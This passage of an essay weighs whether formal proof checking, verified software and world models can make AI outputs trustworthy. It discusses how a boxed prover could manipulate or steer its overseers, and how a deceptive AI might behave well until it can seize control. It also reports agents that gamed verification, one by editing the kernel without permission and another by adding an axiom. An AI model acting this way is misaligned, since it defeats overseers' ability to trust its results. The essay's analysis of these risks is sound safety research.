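If two kernels each miss one accidental error in a thousand and their bugs are unrelated, both will miss about one in a million. That figure means little when a proof's author is looking for an argument that exploits a bug in each kernel, and an AI that is good at mathematics is probably good at finding such arguments.

De Moura's team fixed the bug within about an hour of receiving the report. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the team's next step, a new kernel called con-leche that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that set theory itself contains none. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. Bugs could remain in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, so the team also made a version in another programming language, where the same bug is unlikely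 to occur.

Using an AI to build a checker for AI proofs is somewhat circular, but Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and people can still run kernels that no AI wrote. An AI would now have to get a false theorem past all of these checkers for it to be accepted.

The check of Alpöge's proof used this. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through four questions from mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). They are whether the statement is correct, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not a similar one, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. To settle the third, volunteers wrote a file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

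They also ran the kernels on an inert copy of the proof. Lean source files can execute code while they compile, so a malicious author could use them to tamper with the checker. According to Xataka, nanoda checked the whole proof in 28 minutes, and the proof assumes only the three standard axioms.

### Arbital's provability oracle

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a dialogue about what people could do with an AI if they trusted only this kind of check. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a standard list of axioms from which almost all of mathematics follows. Alice first proposes an AI that only answers questions, which she thinks is obviously safer than one that acts in the world. Bob replies that she is also giving up much of what the AI could do, so she needs to show that it is *much* safer. An AI that could build its own nanotechnology might protect people from other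 AIs. It's less clear how an AI that only answers questions would do this, unless people asked it how to build the nanotechnology.

Alice then adds restrictions one at a time. She puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with only a radio link, and runs it inside three layers of simulation. Bob points out that the AI can still manipulate whoever reads the answers. Alice says it won't know about humans, but Bob thinks it could deduce a lot from its own code. She cuts the answer down to a few bits, but he still doesn't trust its advice. She ends up with the sealed-off prover described earlier, which can give only ZF proofs of theorems chosen beforehand. Its verifier outputs a 1 or a 0 and is then destroyed with thermite.

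Bob agrees that this might work. If the verifier is correct, a 1 means that the theorem follows from the axioms, whatever the AI's goals are. The AI can cheat only by withholding a proof it could have given, so people learn very little from a 0. They never see the proof, so it can't persuade them of anything or carry a hidden message.

Bob then says that the box is useless. Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, and he asks how that would save the world. She says that it could take mathematics further than people would get in two hundred years. Bob replies that MIRI's research rarely depends on whether a particular known conjecture is true. He says that once its researchers knew exactly which theorem they wanted, they almost always soon found out whether it held, and the exceptions lasted about a week. The box would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but it would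 put MIRI's ahead by "maybe a week or a month", because most of the work is thinking up the theorems.

A commenter compares the box to a SAT solver, a program that tries to make a logical formula true by setting each variable to 0 or 1. This comparison makes the box look more useful than Bob admits. The commenter says it hardly matters if the solver hides the solution, because people can find one by asking whether there is a solution that starts with 1, or one that starts with 0, and then doing the same for each remaining variable.

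For example, 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 has exactly one divisor between 1 and its square root, and that divisor fits into 34 binary digits. People could ask the box to prove either that the first digit is 0 or that it is 1, then do the same for each remaining digit. After at most 68 questions they would have the divisor, though the box never printed it. In principle they could get any object this way, including a computer program or the design of a machine, as long as they could describe precisely what they wanted.

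The AI regains some influence if several objects fit the description. Suppose 1,024 designs fit. When people ask whether any of them starts with 1, the AI can withhold the proof and then prove that one starts with 0. By repeating this, it can lead them to whichever design it prefers. If just one design fits, the AI can only refuse. The method's safety therefore depends on how precisely people write the description.

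Alice's last idea is to let the AI suggest the theorems. It might show people the form of a *tiling agent*, an AI that can build a successor with the same goals, which can build another, and so on. This worries Bob a lot. A framework for building AI contains a lot of information from an AI that nobody trusts, and it could contain a trap even if everything proved about it is true. For example, an AI built on the framework might give in to blackmail, or hand over control in return for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. The theorem wouldn't rule out such behavior unless somebody had thought to include that requirement.

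The dialogue is short and uses MIRI's kind of research as its example, so "useless" is too strong. Bob counts only the time his colleagues spent on proofs when proofs took a lot of work. If proofs took almost no work, they might write down twenty rough definitions of a trustworthy agent and use the box to check whether each one leads to something absurd. That would help them come up with theorems faster, too. The box would find only flaws that somebody could state as a theorem, but mathematicians discover many bad definitions by proving such theorems.

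Alice's claim that faster mathematics helps in general is weaker. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that progress in mathematics could lead to faster discoveries in medicine, engineering and other fields that depend on it. AI research is one of those fields, and speeding up all of it equally wouldn't help alignment to finish in time. Bob estimates that the gains would be unequal, with some fields gaining decades and his own a month. Alice gives no reason to expect alignment research to gain more than the rest of AI research, though her argument depends on it.

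### The results of 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an unreleased AI system had solved a problem about fluids that had been open for roughly 90 years. The question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the Navier–Stokes equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the answer, poses it in four versions. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have solved the two in which the answer is yes. Up to 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once for about 88 hours, and verification in Lean took another 17.

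Outsiders have confirmed much of this. De Moura says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that people in the Lean community ran the proof through checkers they had built themselves, and it passed. Clay said within days that the problem had "apparently been settled", though its own review would take longer. The Cambridge finding that the Lean code and the written paper don't match is a problem mostly for people who want to understand the result, since the argument they are reading isn't the one the software checked.

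A stronger claim from November is harder to judge. OpenAI's fluid reaches infinite speed with the help of an outside force, which Clay's rules permit. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, say that a fluid can reach infinite speed without one. But one step of their 79-page paper depends on a file of numerical data they hadn't released with it, and Hindustan Times notes that nobody can fully check the result without the file.

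The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. They form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 45% of the papers had some Lean code, according to Xena. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives a figure of about 42%, but for main results rather than papers.

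The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. None of the three had a Lean version. The manuscripts that did have one still needed outside checks, and Buzzard wrote on 12 November that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests on the collection.

Most of the collection therefore lacks the kind of confirmation that the Riemann proof received in a day. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the most prominent claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. It also reports that the mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release have not endorsed the findings. Another claim is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. Alpöge's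 theorem implies this, so the claim is true whether or not OpenAI's argument for it is valid.

Informal proofs are much less reliable. In 2025 Moran Feldman and Amin Karbasi gave OpenAI's GPT-5 five new conjectures in combinatorial optimization, and some of its proofs looked plausible but were wrong. After attempting ten research-level problems, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it's hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without experts.

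Selection makes this worse. Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that when OpenAI published ten results in the summer of 2026, it didn't say how many other problems it had spent money on without getting a solution. This doesn't matter for results with a sound Lean proof, because earlier failures don't affect whether the proof is valid. It matters a great deal for informal proofs, because someone who picks the most convincing of many attempts will also pick the most convincing mistakes.

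Even with working software and honest experts, people can disagree about whether a formal statement captures the intended problem. The five physicists who vouched for OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof confirmed that its Lean code fits the problem. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes this kind of "weak" existence proof unless the author also establishes further properties of the theory, which he thinks OpenAI has not done. He is disputing whether OpenAI proved the theorem people cared about, not whether the roughly one million lines of code are valid, so Lean's kernel cannot settle his objection.

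On the whole, these events support Bob on his first two points. People have confirmed an extraordinary theorem without trusting the AI that helped prove it or understanding how the proof works, although the kernel bugs show that the verifier's correctness was a bigger assumption than it seemed. The theorems have also had little effect outside mathematics so far. Edward Witten, who helped write the official Yang–Mills problem, told Mint that the proof is a "very important milestone" but probably won't change how physicists work. However, only a few months have passed, and some of the results may have uses that nobody has noticed yet.

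The third point needs a qualification, because an AI can safely supply anything between the axioms and a goal that people chose themselves. In August a group of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, and Anthropic says that people wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. The agents devised the intermediate theorems themselves, about 30,300 according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Nobody had to vet those theorems, because a badly chosen one can only make the proof fail. Letting an AI propose theorems becomes dangerous when people act on them by building what they describe.

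### Theorems that might matter

People can already state and prove some guarantees about learning systems. Suppose that an AI makes a harmful mistake in an unknown share *r* of situations, and that people observe a share *s* in *m* independent trials. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, bounds the chance that the two differ by at least some margin *ε*:

P(|*s* − *r*| ≥ *ε*) ≤ 2*e*<sup>−2*mε*²</sup>

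With 10,000 trials and a margin of 2 percentage points, the right-hand side is about 0.0007. A proof assistant can verify the theorem down to the axioms. But like the earlier rule for random tests, the theorem applies to later use only if that use resembles the trials. A deceptive AI that behaves well until it has a real chance to take control would violate this assumption, even though the theorem would still be true.

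It would be more useful to prove that a particular trained network never tries to take control, whatever its input. The network is a long list of numbers, so it is already precisely defined, but nobody has a mathematical definition of "tries to take control". People can catch a mistake in the definition of `IsPrime` because they know what a prime is and can notice that 98 isn't one. They have far fewer clear examples for testing a definition of trying to take control, and a guarantee based on a wrong definition would look just as solid as one based on a right definition.

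Finding the right statement to prove can be hard even for more abstract problems, such as tiling agents. Under the obvious requirement, an agent approves a successor only if it can prove that the successor's reasoning is sound. Such an agent can approve only successors that reason from weaker axioms than its own, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system of ordinary strength can't prove its own consistency. Researchers therefore need a different requirement. A theorem-prover could quickly show which of their proposals fail, but it can't determine which one captures what they meant by trust.

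Cryptography is the best source of important theorems that people can state today. A typical security theorem is that anyone who could break an encryption scheme could also efficiently solve a mathematical problem that people believe is hard, but usually haven't proved to be. An unconditional proof that ordinary public-key encryption is secure would also prove that P ≠ NP. Both kinds of statement are precise enough to give to the box, and a proof could help companies protect the weights of a dangerous model from thieves.

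AI is also getting better at finding weaknesses in cryptography. Willison mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 on having Claude look for them, and it found some. An attack is often very easy to check because people can run it, but a working attack on a widely used scheme makes everyone less secure until they replace it. Proofs that cost little to produce would help whoever used them first.

Even the best outcome here would not be pivotal on its own. Thieves can bribe an employee instead of breaking the encryption. Like Yudkowsky's sponge, even perfectly safe weights would not stop a competitor from training a dangerous model from scratch.

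## Software proved against a specification

If any checkable output is pivotal, verified software is a good candidate. A program is a precisely defined mathematical object, so people can prove theorems about what it will do on every possible input. People also run a program as soon as they have it, perhaps to control a power grid or protect the weights of a dangerous AI, whereas a proof about fluids may go unused for decades.

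### Proving that a program sorts

Suppose you ask an AI for a program that sorts a list of numbers. To check it by proof, you need a formal specification of what the program must do, the code, a proof that the code meets the specification on every input, and a proof assistant to check the proof.

A natural first specification is that the output must be in order, meaning that no number in it is larger than the next. In a notation close to Lean's, this program satisfies it:

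```
def sort (xs : List ℕ) : List ℕ := []
```

The program returns an empty list whatever you give it. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so the proof takes one step and the checker correctly accepts it. You could add that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, but then a program could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The specification has to fix how many times each number appears:

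```
theorem sort_correct : ∀ xs,
  InOrder (sort xs) ∧ ∀ v, count v (sort xs) = count v xs
```

Each input now has exactly one acceptable output, and the AI has to write a program that really sorts. Here is a simple one, in which `y :: ys` means a list that starts with `y` and continues with `ys`:

```
def insert (x : ℕ) : List ℕ → List ℕ
  | []      => [x]
  | y :: ys => if x ≤ y then x :: y :: ys else y :: insert x ys

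def sort : List ℕ → List ℕ
  | []      => []
  | x :: xs => insert x (sort xs)
```

The proof shows that inserting *x* into an ordered list keeps the list in order. If *x* is no larger than the first number, *y*, it goes in front. If *x* is larger, *y* stays in front and the program inserts *x* into the rest. The rest is a shorter ordered list, so we can assume by induction that it stays in order, and *y* belongs in front because everything in the rest is at least *y*. Either way, the list gains one copy of *x* and loses nothing. The program sorts by starting with an empty list and inserting one number at a time, so its output is correct for lists of any length.

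The specification is still incomplete, because a program that tries every possible ordering until it finds the right one also satisfies the theorem. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orderings, so at a billion a second it could take 77 years. The difference between what a specification requires and what people want is the *specification gap*. People know what they want from sorting well enough to close most of the gap by thinking of a few silly programs that the specification should rule out.

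### An operating system with a proof

For years the best-known verified program was seL4, a kernel. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code in it. The proof covers 7,500 lines of the C and is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line it covers. The project took about 25 person-years, with around twelve spent verifying the kernel and most of the rest spent building tools.

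The original 2009 proof left out 1,200 lines of assembly and boot code and assumed that the compiler and hardware worked. The group later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, which removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. They also proved that the specification implies strong security properties, which closed part of the specification gap, but Trustworthy Systems warns that users may expect things of the kernel that these properties don't capture.

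seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* argues that assumptions aren't a defect, because a complete list lets people concentrate on a few small points instead of thousands of lines of code. This is a fair defence, though the single assumption that the hardware works covers a very complicated object. The seL4 project advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead, since they are much more likely to cause trouble.

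Verifying a kernel of fewer than 10,000 lines took 25 person-years, and hardly anyone could put that much work into ordinary software. People already knew how to verify a kernel and lacked only the labour, which AI might supply.

### Code and proofs from AI

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, measured how often AI models could write a program from a formal specification and prove that the program meets it. They call this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding" from a loose description in ordinary language. They collected 12,504 specifications in three languages and tested nine models on most of those that passed quality checks, usually with five attempts per task.

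| Language | Specifications collected | Tasks in the main test | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus (for Rust) | 2,334 | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Dafny and Verus fill in many steps of a proof automatically, while in Lean the author must write more of them. Bursuc and colleagues reported another 4,006 Lean tasks separately because they had weaker specifications. The best model solved 38% of those tasks.

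They also read a random sample of successful solutions. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications badly translated from another language, usually by an AI. In some of these cases the models gave trivial solutions, much like the empty list. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, a valid proof showed that a program did something other than what the original author intended. Although these were small exercises, typically solvable in under 100 lines, models sometimes tried to get around the proof-checker, and the researchers added checks to catch this.

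*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the harder task of writing and verifying 43 whole code repositories in Lean, with 2,705 specifications between them. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories. The paper counts only complete repositories as solved, because an unproved specification may hide a real bug. Each run lasted at most 90 minutes, and some agents were still writing proofs when time ran out, so the scores partly reflect the time limit.

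In a few cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one that was easier to verify. The agent gave up speed because the specifications didn't mention it. The sorting program that tries every ordering is a more extreme example of the same problem.

*Vero* has a partial remedy for bad specifications. An agent that can't meet a specification may instead submit a proof that no program could meet it, or that several specifications contradict one another. This exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. But it finds only specifications that are impossible to meet, and the dangerous ones are often too easy to meet. For example, a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in order is consistent, but a program that always returns an empty list would meet it.

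The most impressive result so far is the verification of xv6, a small kernel used in teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), two computer scientists at MIT, describe in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* how they verified it in 102 days with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines. Even if both of them worked on nothing else, that is a little over half a person-year. This is far less labor than seL4 took, although the comparison is a bit unfair because the seL4 team also had to design the kernel and invent many of the methods, and the two proofs establish different things.

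Kaashoek and Zeldovich guided the agents closely, with instructions about three times as long as their paper. But they didn't have to inspect the proofs, because the proof assistant Rocq checked them. They started from the bytes that the processor runs, so the proof also covers the boot code and assembly that seL4's original proof left out.

Their main theorem is about what appears on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages in response. The theorem covers every way the processor's cores can interleave their work, as well as sudden power cuts. A person can read and judge a statement like this without understanding the file system. The agents wrote many intermediate specifications, and a mistake in one of those can only make the proof fail, as with the intermediate theorems in Claude's proof of Fermat's Last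 Theorem.

A system that never prints anything would also satisfy the theorem, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 to check that it does print. Combining a proof with a test was sensible, because a single test is enough to show that a program can do something, but ruling out any other behavior requires a proof.

The agents sometimes cheated. One had to prove that no other process could interfere while the kernel was creating a file. It couldn't, because a bug in the kernel made the claim it needed unprovable. On one attempt it changed the kernel, and on another it added the claim as an axiom. The researchers caught the first change because the agent had no permission to alter the official code, and the second because their software automatically listed every axiom in use. In *Vero*, too, the grader rejected some of GPT-5.5's proofs as cheating. A proof-checker is a good defence against an agent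 trying to pass, but only if someone also controls the code, the specification and the axioms.

Code that only has to pass tests is much quicker to produce. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, reported a port of Bun to the language Rust that involved 535,496 lines and took 11 days, about eighty times as much code as xv6 in about a ninth of the time. The tests show that the new version behaves correctly on the cases somebody thought to include.

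A port is one of the easier things to specify, since the new program should do whatever the old one did. Proving this for Bun would still be a huge job, and a port proved to match the original perfectly would keep all the old bugs. But as long as companies can get half a million lines of code in 11 days without a proof, most will probably do without one.

### Provably safe systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of AI more intelligent than people, because even a superintelligence can't do what is provably impossible.

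Their plan relies on *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. People would write the specification with help from AI. AI would write the code and the proof, but not the proof-checker. Special hardware would check the proof and refuse to run code without a valid one.

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate this with a terrorist group that wants to use AI to make and release a deadly virus. The group would fail at every stage, because the chips wouldn't run an uncertified AI, the DNA synthesizer wouldn't work without a proof of safety, and the drones wouldn't fly. They would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to the GPUs that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

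This would be pivotal even in Yudkowsky's narrow sense. If every powerful chip blocked uncertified AIs, the careless company that catches up six months later would have nothing to run its system on. But much of the work would be political, because proving that a chip obeys its specification doesn't make anyone buy it. Chip makers everywhere would have to adopt the standard, and somebody would have to deal with the chips already in use.

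Tegmark and Omohundro argue that nothing short of proof is enough, citing Gödel's completeness theorem, according to which any statement true in all models has a proof. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This argument works if proofs can be any length. But a device with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The only proof of a true property might be a check of every state, which would be too long for anyone to write down. So a system can be safe even if no one will ever prove it, and failing to find a proof doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

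A more practical problem is that a specification can fail to capture what people intend. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to formalize and suggest beginning with easier goals, such as keeping anyone without valid credentials out of a computer. They consider that goal quite easy to specify, but software proved to meet it could still let in a thief with a stolen password.

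Tegmark and Omohundro's plan also doesn't apply directly to today's AI systems, which are neural networks. They think networks are probably too messy to verify, so they want AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They concede that an AI may need human-level general intelligence to do this with its own knowledge, in which case the method might not be available until AI is already dangerous. They hope instead that a second AI can analyze the network from outside and extract what it has learned. Nobody has shown how to do this for a whole large language model.

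### A model of the world

A theorem about sorting depends on nothing outside the computer. A theorem that a machine will never make a dangerous virus depends on what viruses do to people. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out what a guarantee of this sort would need:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings;
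- a *safety specification*, which describes the effects that are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the model.

They rank world models by how much safety each would provide. A simulator that an AI has learned and nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. At the top, no model is necessary because the guarantee holds in every possible world, as it does for the sorting program.

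Andrew Dickson objects that proofs about the physical world need models that nobody has. For the DNA synthesizer, proving that a sequence is harmless would require predicting what a living cell does with it and what the result does inside a human body. Better physics wouldn't be enough because, as Dalrymple and colleagues themselves point out, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that can't be deduced from physical laws alone.

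They had anticipated the general objection and offer three replies. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose that a model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, and that an AI provably behaves safely for *n* steps according to the model. The probability that it behaves safely in reality is then at least

(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>

This is honest, but a strong guarantee requires a very small *ε*. A controller that acts once a minute takes 525,600 steps a year. With *ε* at one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 59% chance of a safe year. To guarantee 99.9%, *ε* would have to be about one in 500 million. By the earlier rule for random tests, establishing that rate from observation alone would take about 3,000 years without an error. People would need some other reason to trust the model that much, such as a very good understanding of the equipment.

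Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which is possible only if sufficiently accurate models of the world can exist. But an attacker needs to predict the results of just one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover everything that might go wrong. Someone can know that a particular poison is deadly without being able to certify that any other substance is safe. People might also be unable to read the AI's model, and would then have to trust the AI about what the model implies.

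Their remaining reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This seems right, and is a good reason to build such models. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this with approximate models, but they could also allow generous safety margins and learn from the bridges that fell. Nobody knows what a safety margin would look like against an opponent that searches for a case where the model is wrong.

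Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that the system is safe whatever people do, within some broad range, instead of predicting what they will do. This works for a lift, which can be built not to move with its doors open. It works less well for an AI that gives advice, since nearly any useful advice could do harm if people reacted to it badly enough.

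Dickson's objection is strong against guarantees about biology or society but much weaker against guarantees about computers, which engineers designed to follow simple rules. It still has some force for computers. While verifying xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the standard formal model of the processor. If they had missed it, their proof could have been flawless and still described a machine slightly different from the real one.

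### ARIA's change of plan

The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple started it, and his original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks each output against a specification.

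The programme has since given up part of that plan. Its current director, Nora Ammann, explained in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that AI had improved faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialized AI models to building tools that any AI can use for modelling and proof. It also cancelled a planned round of funding for physical systems and made cybersecurity its first priority. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser.

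ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that events falsified the hypothesis that risky AI might not be made openly available. A safe gateway to powerful AI isn't much protection if people can get the same AI another way. The latest funding call, open until 1 July 2026, invited some teams to build and verify security-critical software and others to attack the results. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

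The people who worked hardest on the original idea concluded that the world probably wouldn't adopt it in time, so they turned to a goal that doesn't require everyone's agreement. None of this shows that the original idea was wrong in principle. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions, so part of the money goes to tools that help people find hidden mistakes in them.

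### Finding and repairing flaws

A more modest hope is that AI could find and repair enough flaws in existing software to deny an advantage to attackers, including AI attackers. This wouldn't require new chips or a treaty, and the companies that maintain the software already want it.

People can easily confirm a reported flaw by running the input that triggers it on an isolated copy of the program, but it is much harder to confirm that no flaws remain. Bursuc and colleagues mention a serious flaw in Bash, a widely used program for typing commands, that went undiscovered for 25 years. Repairs are also hard to confirm. People can check that the reported input no longer causes trouble, but the repair may miss a closely related input or introduce a new flaw, and an untrusted AI could do either on purpose.

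Some arithmetic shows how thorough defenders would have to be. Suppose that a program has 100 serious flaws and that an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each one. If defenders find and repair 90% of them first, each flaw has a 5% chance of being one that the attacker finds and the defenders missed. The attacker then gets in with probability

1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>

which is more than 99%. If defenders repair 99% of the flaws, the probability falls to about 39%. This assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar AI systems, the attacker will mostly find flaws that the defenders have already repaired, so the real figure could be much lower. It would be higher if the attacker had the better AI, or if many users were slow to install the repairs. Defenders would gain a lot from getting each new model first.

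Proof can avoid this race by ruling out whole classes of flaws without finding them one by one. Lean's developers used both approaches in 2026, when they repaired their proof-checking kernel and then built a verified one. The xv6 project found 11 bugs, or about one for every 600 lines, in an operating-system kernel that students have read for years. At least one could crash the whole system, and the project found it because a proof could not be completed where a check was missing. After the repairs, the theorem covers the entire kernel.

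Verified software has also been tested against real attackers. Ammann cites an earlier programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which expert teams tried for a long time to break into systems protected by verified components such as seL4. The components held up, even in a helicopter with people on board. This is valuable evidence because the attackers could target anything the specification had left out. But they were human, and a stronger AI might try attacks they didn't.

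How well a verified kernel can contain an AI depends on which properties people have proved about it. The theorem about xv6's sandbox guarantees that an untrusted program can't damage the kernel. But Kaashoek and Zeldovich haven't proved that one process can't leak information to another, so an AI in the sandbox might still read secrets. The seL4 proofs do cover confidentiality. Neither kernel's proofs cover attacks that exploit physical faults in memory chips, which Yudkowsky asked Critch about. The xv6 proof assumes that memory always returns a value that was actually written there, so the theorem doesn't cover an attack that flips stored bits.

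Most software is still unverified and far larger than xv6. If costs keep falling, people could start by verifying the parts that other software relies on, such as kernels and encryption libraries. That would take away some of the "free energy" that Christiano wants to use up before an unaligned AI can. Verified software is probably the best example so far of a checkable contribution that reduces the risk directly. An AI could still get what it wants by persuading or paying people. A secure computer also protects whoever controls it, which could be a company training a dangerous AI or the AI itself.

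## New hardware and other physical designs

Verified software can keep intruders out of a computer, but it can't stop a careless rival from training a dangerous AI on its own computers. Stopping that rival by force would require acting on the physical world, which is one reason physical designs dominate the lists of pivotal acts. Yudkowsky's usual example, melting all the GPUs, would need advanced nanotechnology. Arbital's list includes uploading human researchers and enhancing human intelligence, which would give the world far more capable people to work on alignment without acting against the rival.

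Physical designs also seem to need less cooperation than ARIA's gatekeepers did. A single group could in principle build a brain scanner without anyone else's agreement, but it would have to know what the scanner or nanomachine it built really does.

### The air conditioner

If somebody sent the design of an air conditioner back to the thirteenth century, a skilled metalworker could follow every drawing of the pipes, the pump, the valve and the fluid sealed inside. The machine works because a liquid takes in heat when it evaporates, and because its boiling point depends on the pressure. The pump squeezes the vapour until it turns to liquid outside the house and gives off heat. The valve lowers the pressure, so the liquid boils indoors and takes in heat from the room. The metalworker may know that a wet cloth cools as it dries, but she doesn't know that boiling points depend on pressure, so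 she could check every line of the drawings and still not predict that the machine would cool the air.

In point 36 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls such a design "magic" because it relies on regularities its readers don't know. His main concern is the human brain, which people understand very poorly and which is subject to optical illusions, hypnosis and other strange effects. He therefore expects a strong AI to find ways of influencing people that they couldn't understand even if they saw its strategy. He allows that a superintelligence might not beat a person at something as simple as tic-tac-toe, so the analogy is stronger in domains that people understand poorly.

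The metalworker can also build the machine, switch it on and feel cold air within minutes, but she still won't know what else the machine does. From about 1930, manufacturers filled refrigerators and air conditioners with chlorofluorocarbons, gases that chemists had chosen because they don't burn and aren't poisonous. Engineers understood these machines thoroughly, and millions of them worked, but in 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that the gases could destroy the ozone layer.

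### Radio chips that look like QR codes

At the end of 2024, a team from Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published a method in *Nature Communications* for designing parts of radio chips with deep learning. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the team, said of the results, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better" (Wireless Design Online's *AI Slashes Cost And Time For Chip Design* (2025)).

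A radio chip contains transistors and flat metal shapes that guide high-frequency signals between them. Engineers usually start with a familiar shape, such as a coil, and adjust its dimensions. The Princeton method starts with a grid in which each square is either metal or empty. The largest grid, half a millimetre across, has 25 squares on each side and allows 2<sup>625</sup> patterns, or about 10<sup>188</sup>.

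A full simulation of each candidate would take far too long, so the team trained neural networks to predict a pattern's electrical behaviour from its picture. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* describes how the team then generated 4,000 random patterns, used a network to predict how each would behave, selected those closest to the target, and altered them at random to make the next 4,000. Designing a structure 300 micrometres across took about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods. The team manufactured some of the designs, which performed much as the networks had predicted.

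*Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, describes an amplifier that works from 30 to 94 GHz, delivers between 47 and 89 milliwatts, and has an efficiency of 16% to 24.7%. Anyone with the right instruments can confirm these figures without understanding the arbitrary-looking metal pattern at the amplifier's output. The method also produces faulty designs, which Sengupta says human designers still have to correct.

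Engineers who look at these patterns are better off than the metalworker because they know the laws that the patterns obey, and the search could reward only effects that the simulator included. They lack a short explanation of why a particular pattern works, but they can predict what it will do by simulating it. The metalworker couldn't predict the cold air even with unlimited patience, because she doesn't know the laws.

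Some earlier experiments ran a search on real hardware instead of a simulator. Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to wire up a reconfigurable chip so that it could tell a high tone from a low one. It succeeded, but *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) reports that the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and exploited manufacturing quirks of that one chip. It also relied on parts that weren't connected to the rest. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts another experiment, in which Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave. The algorithm instead built a radio receiver that picked up a wave from its surroundings. These circuits are closer to Yudkowsky's air conditioner, since they passed their tests by using physical effects that nobody had thought to model.

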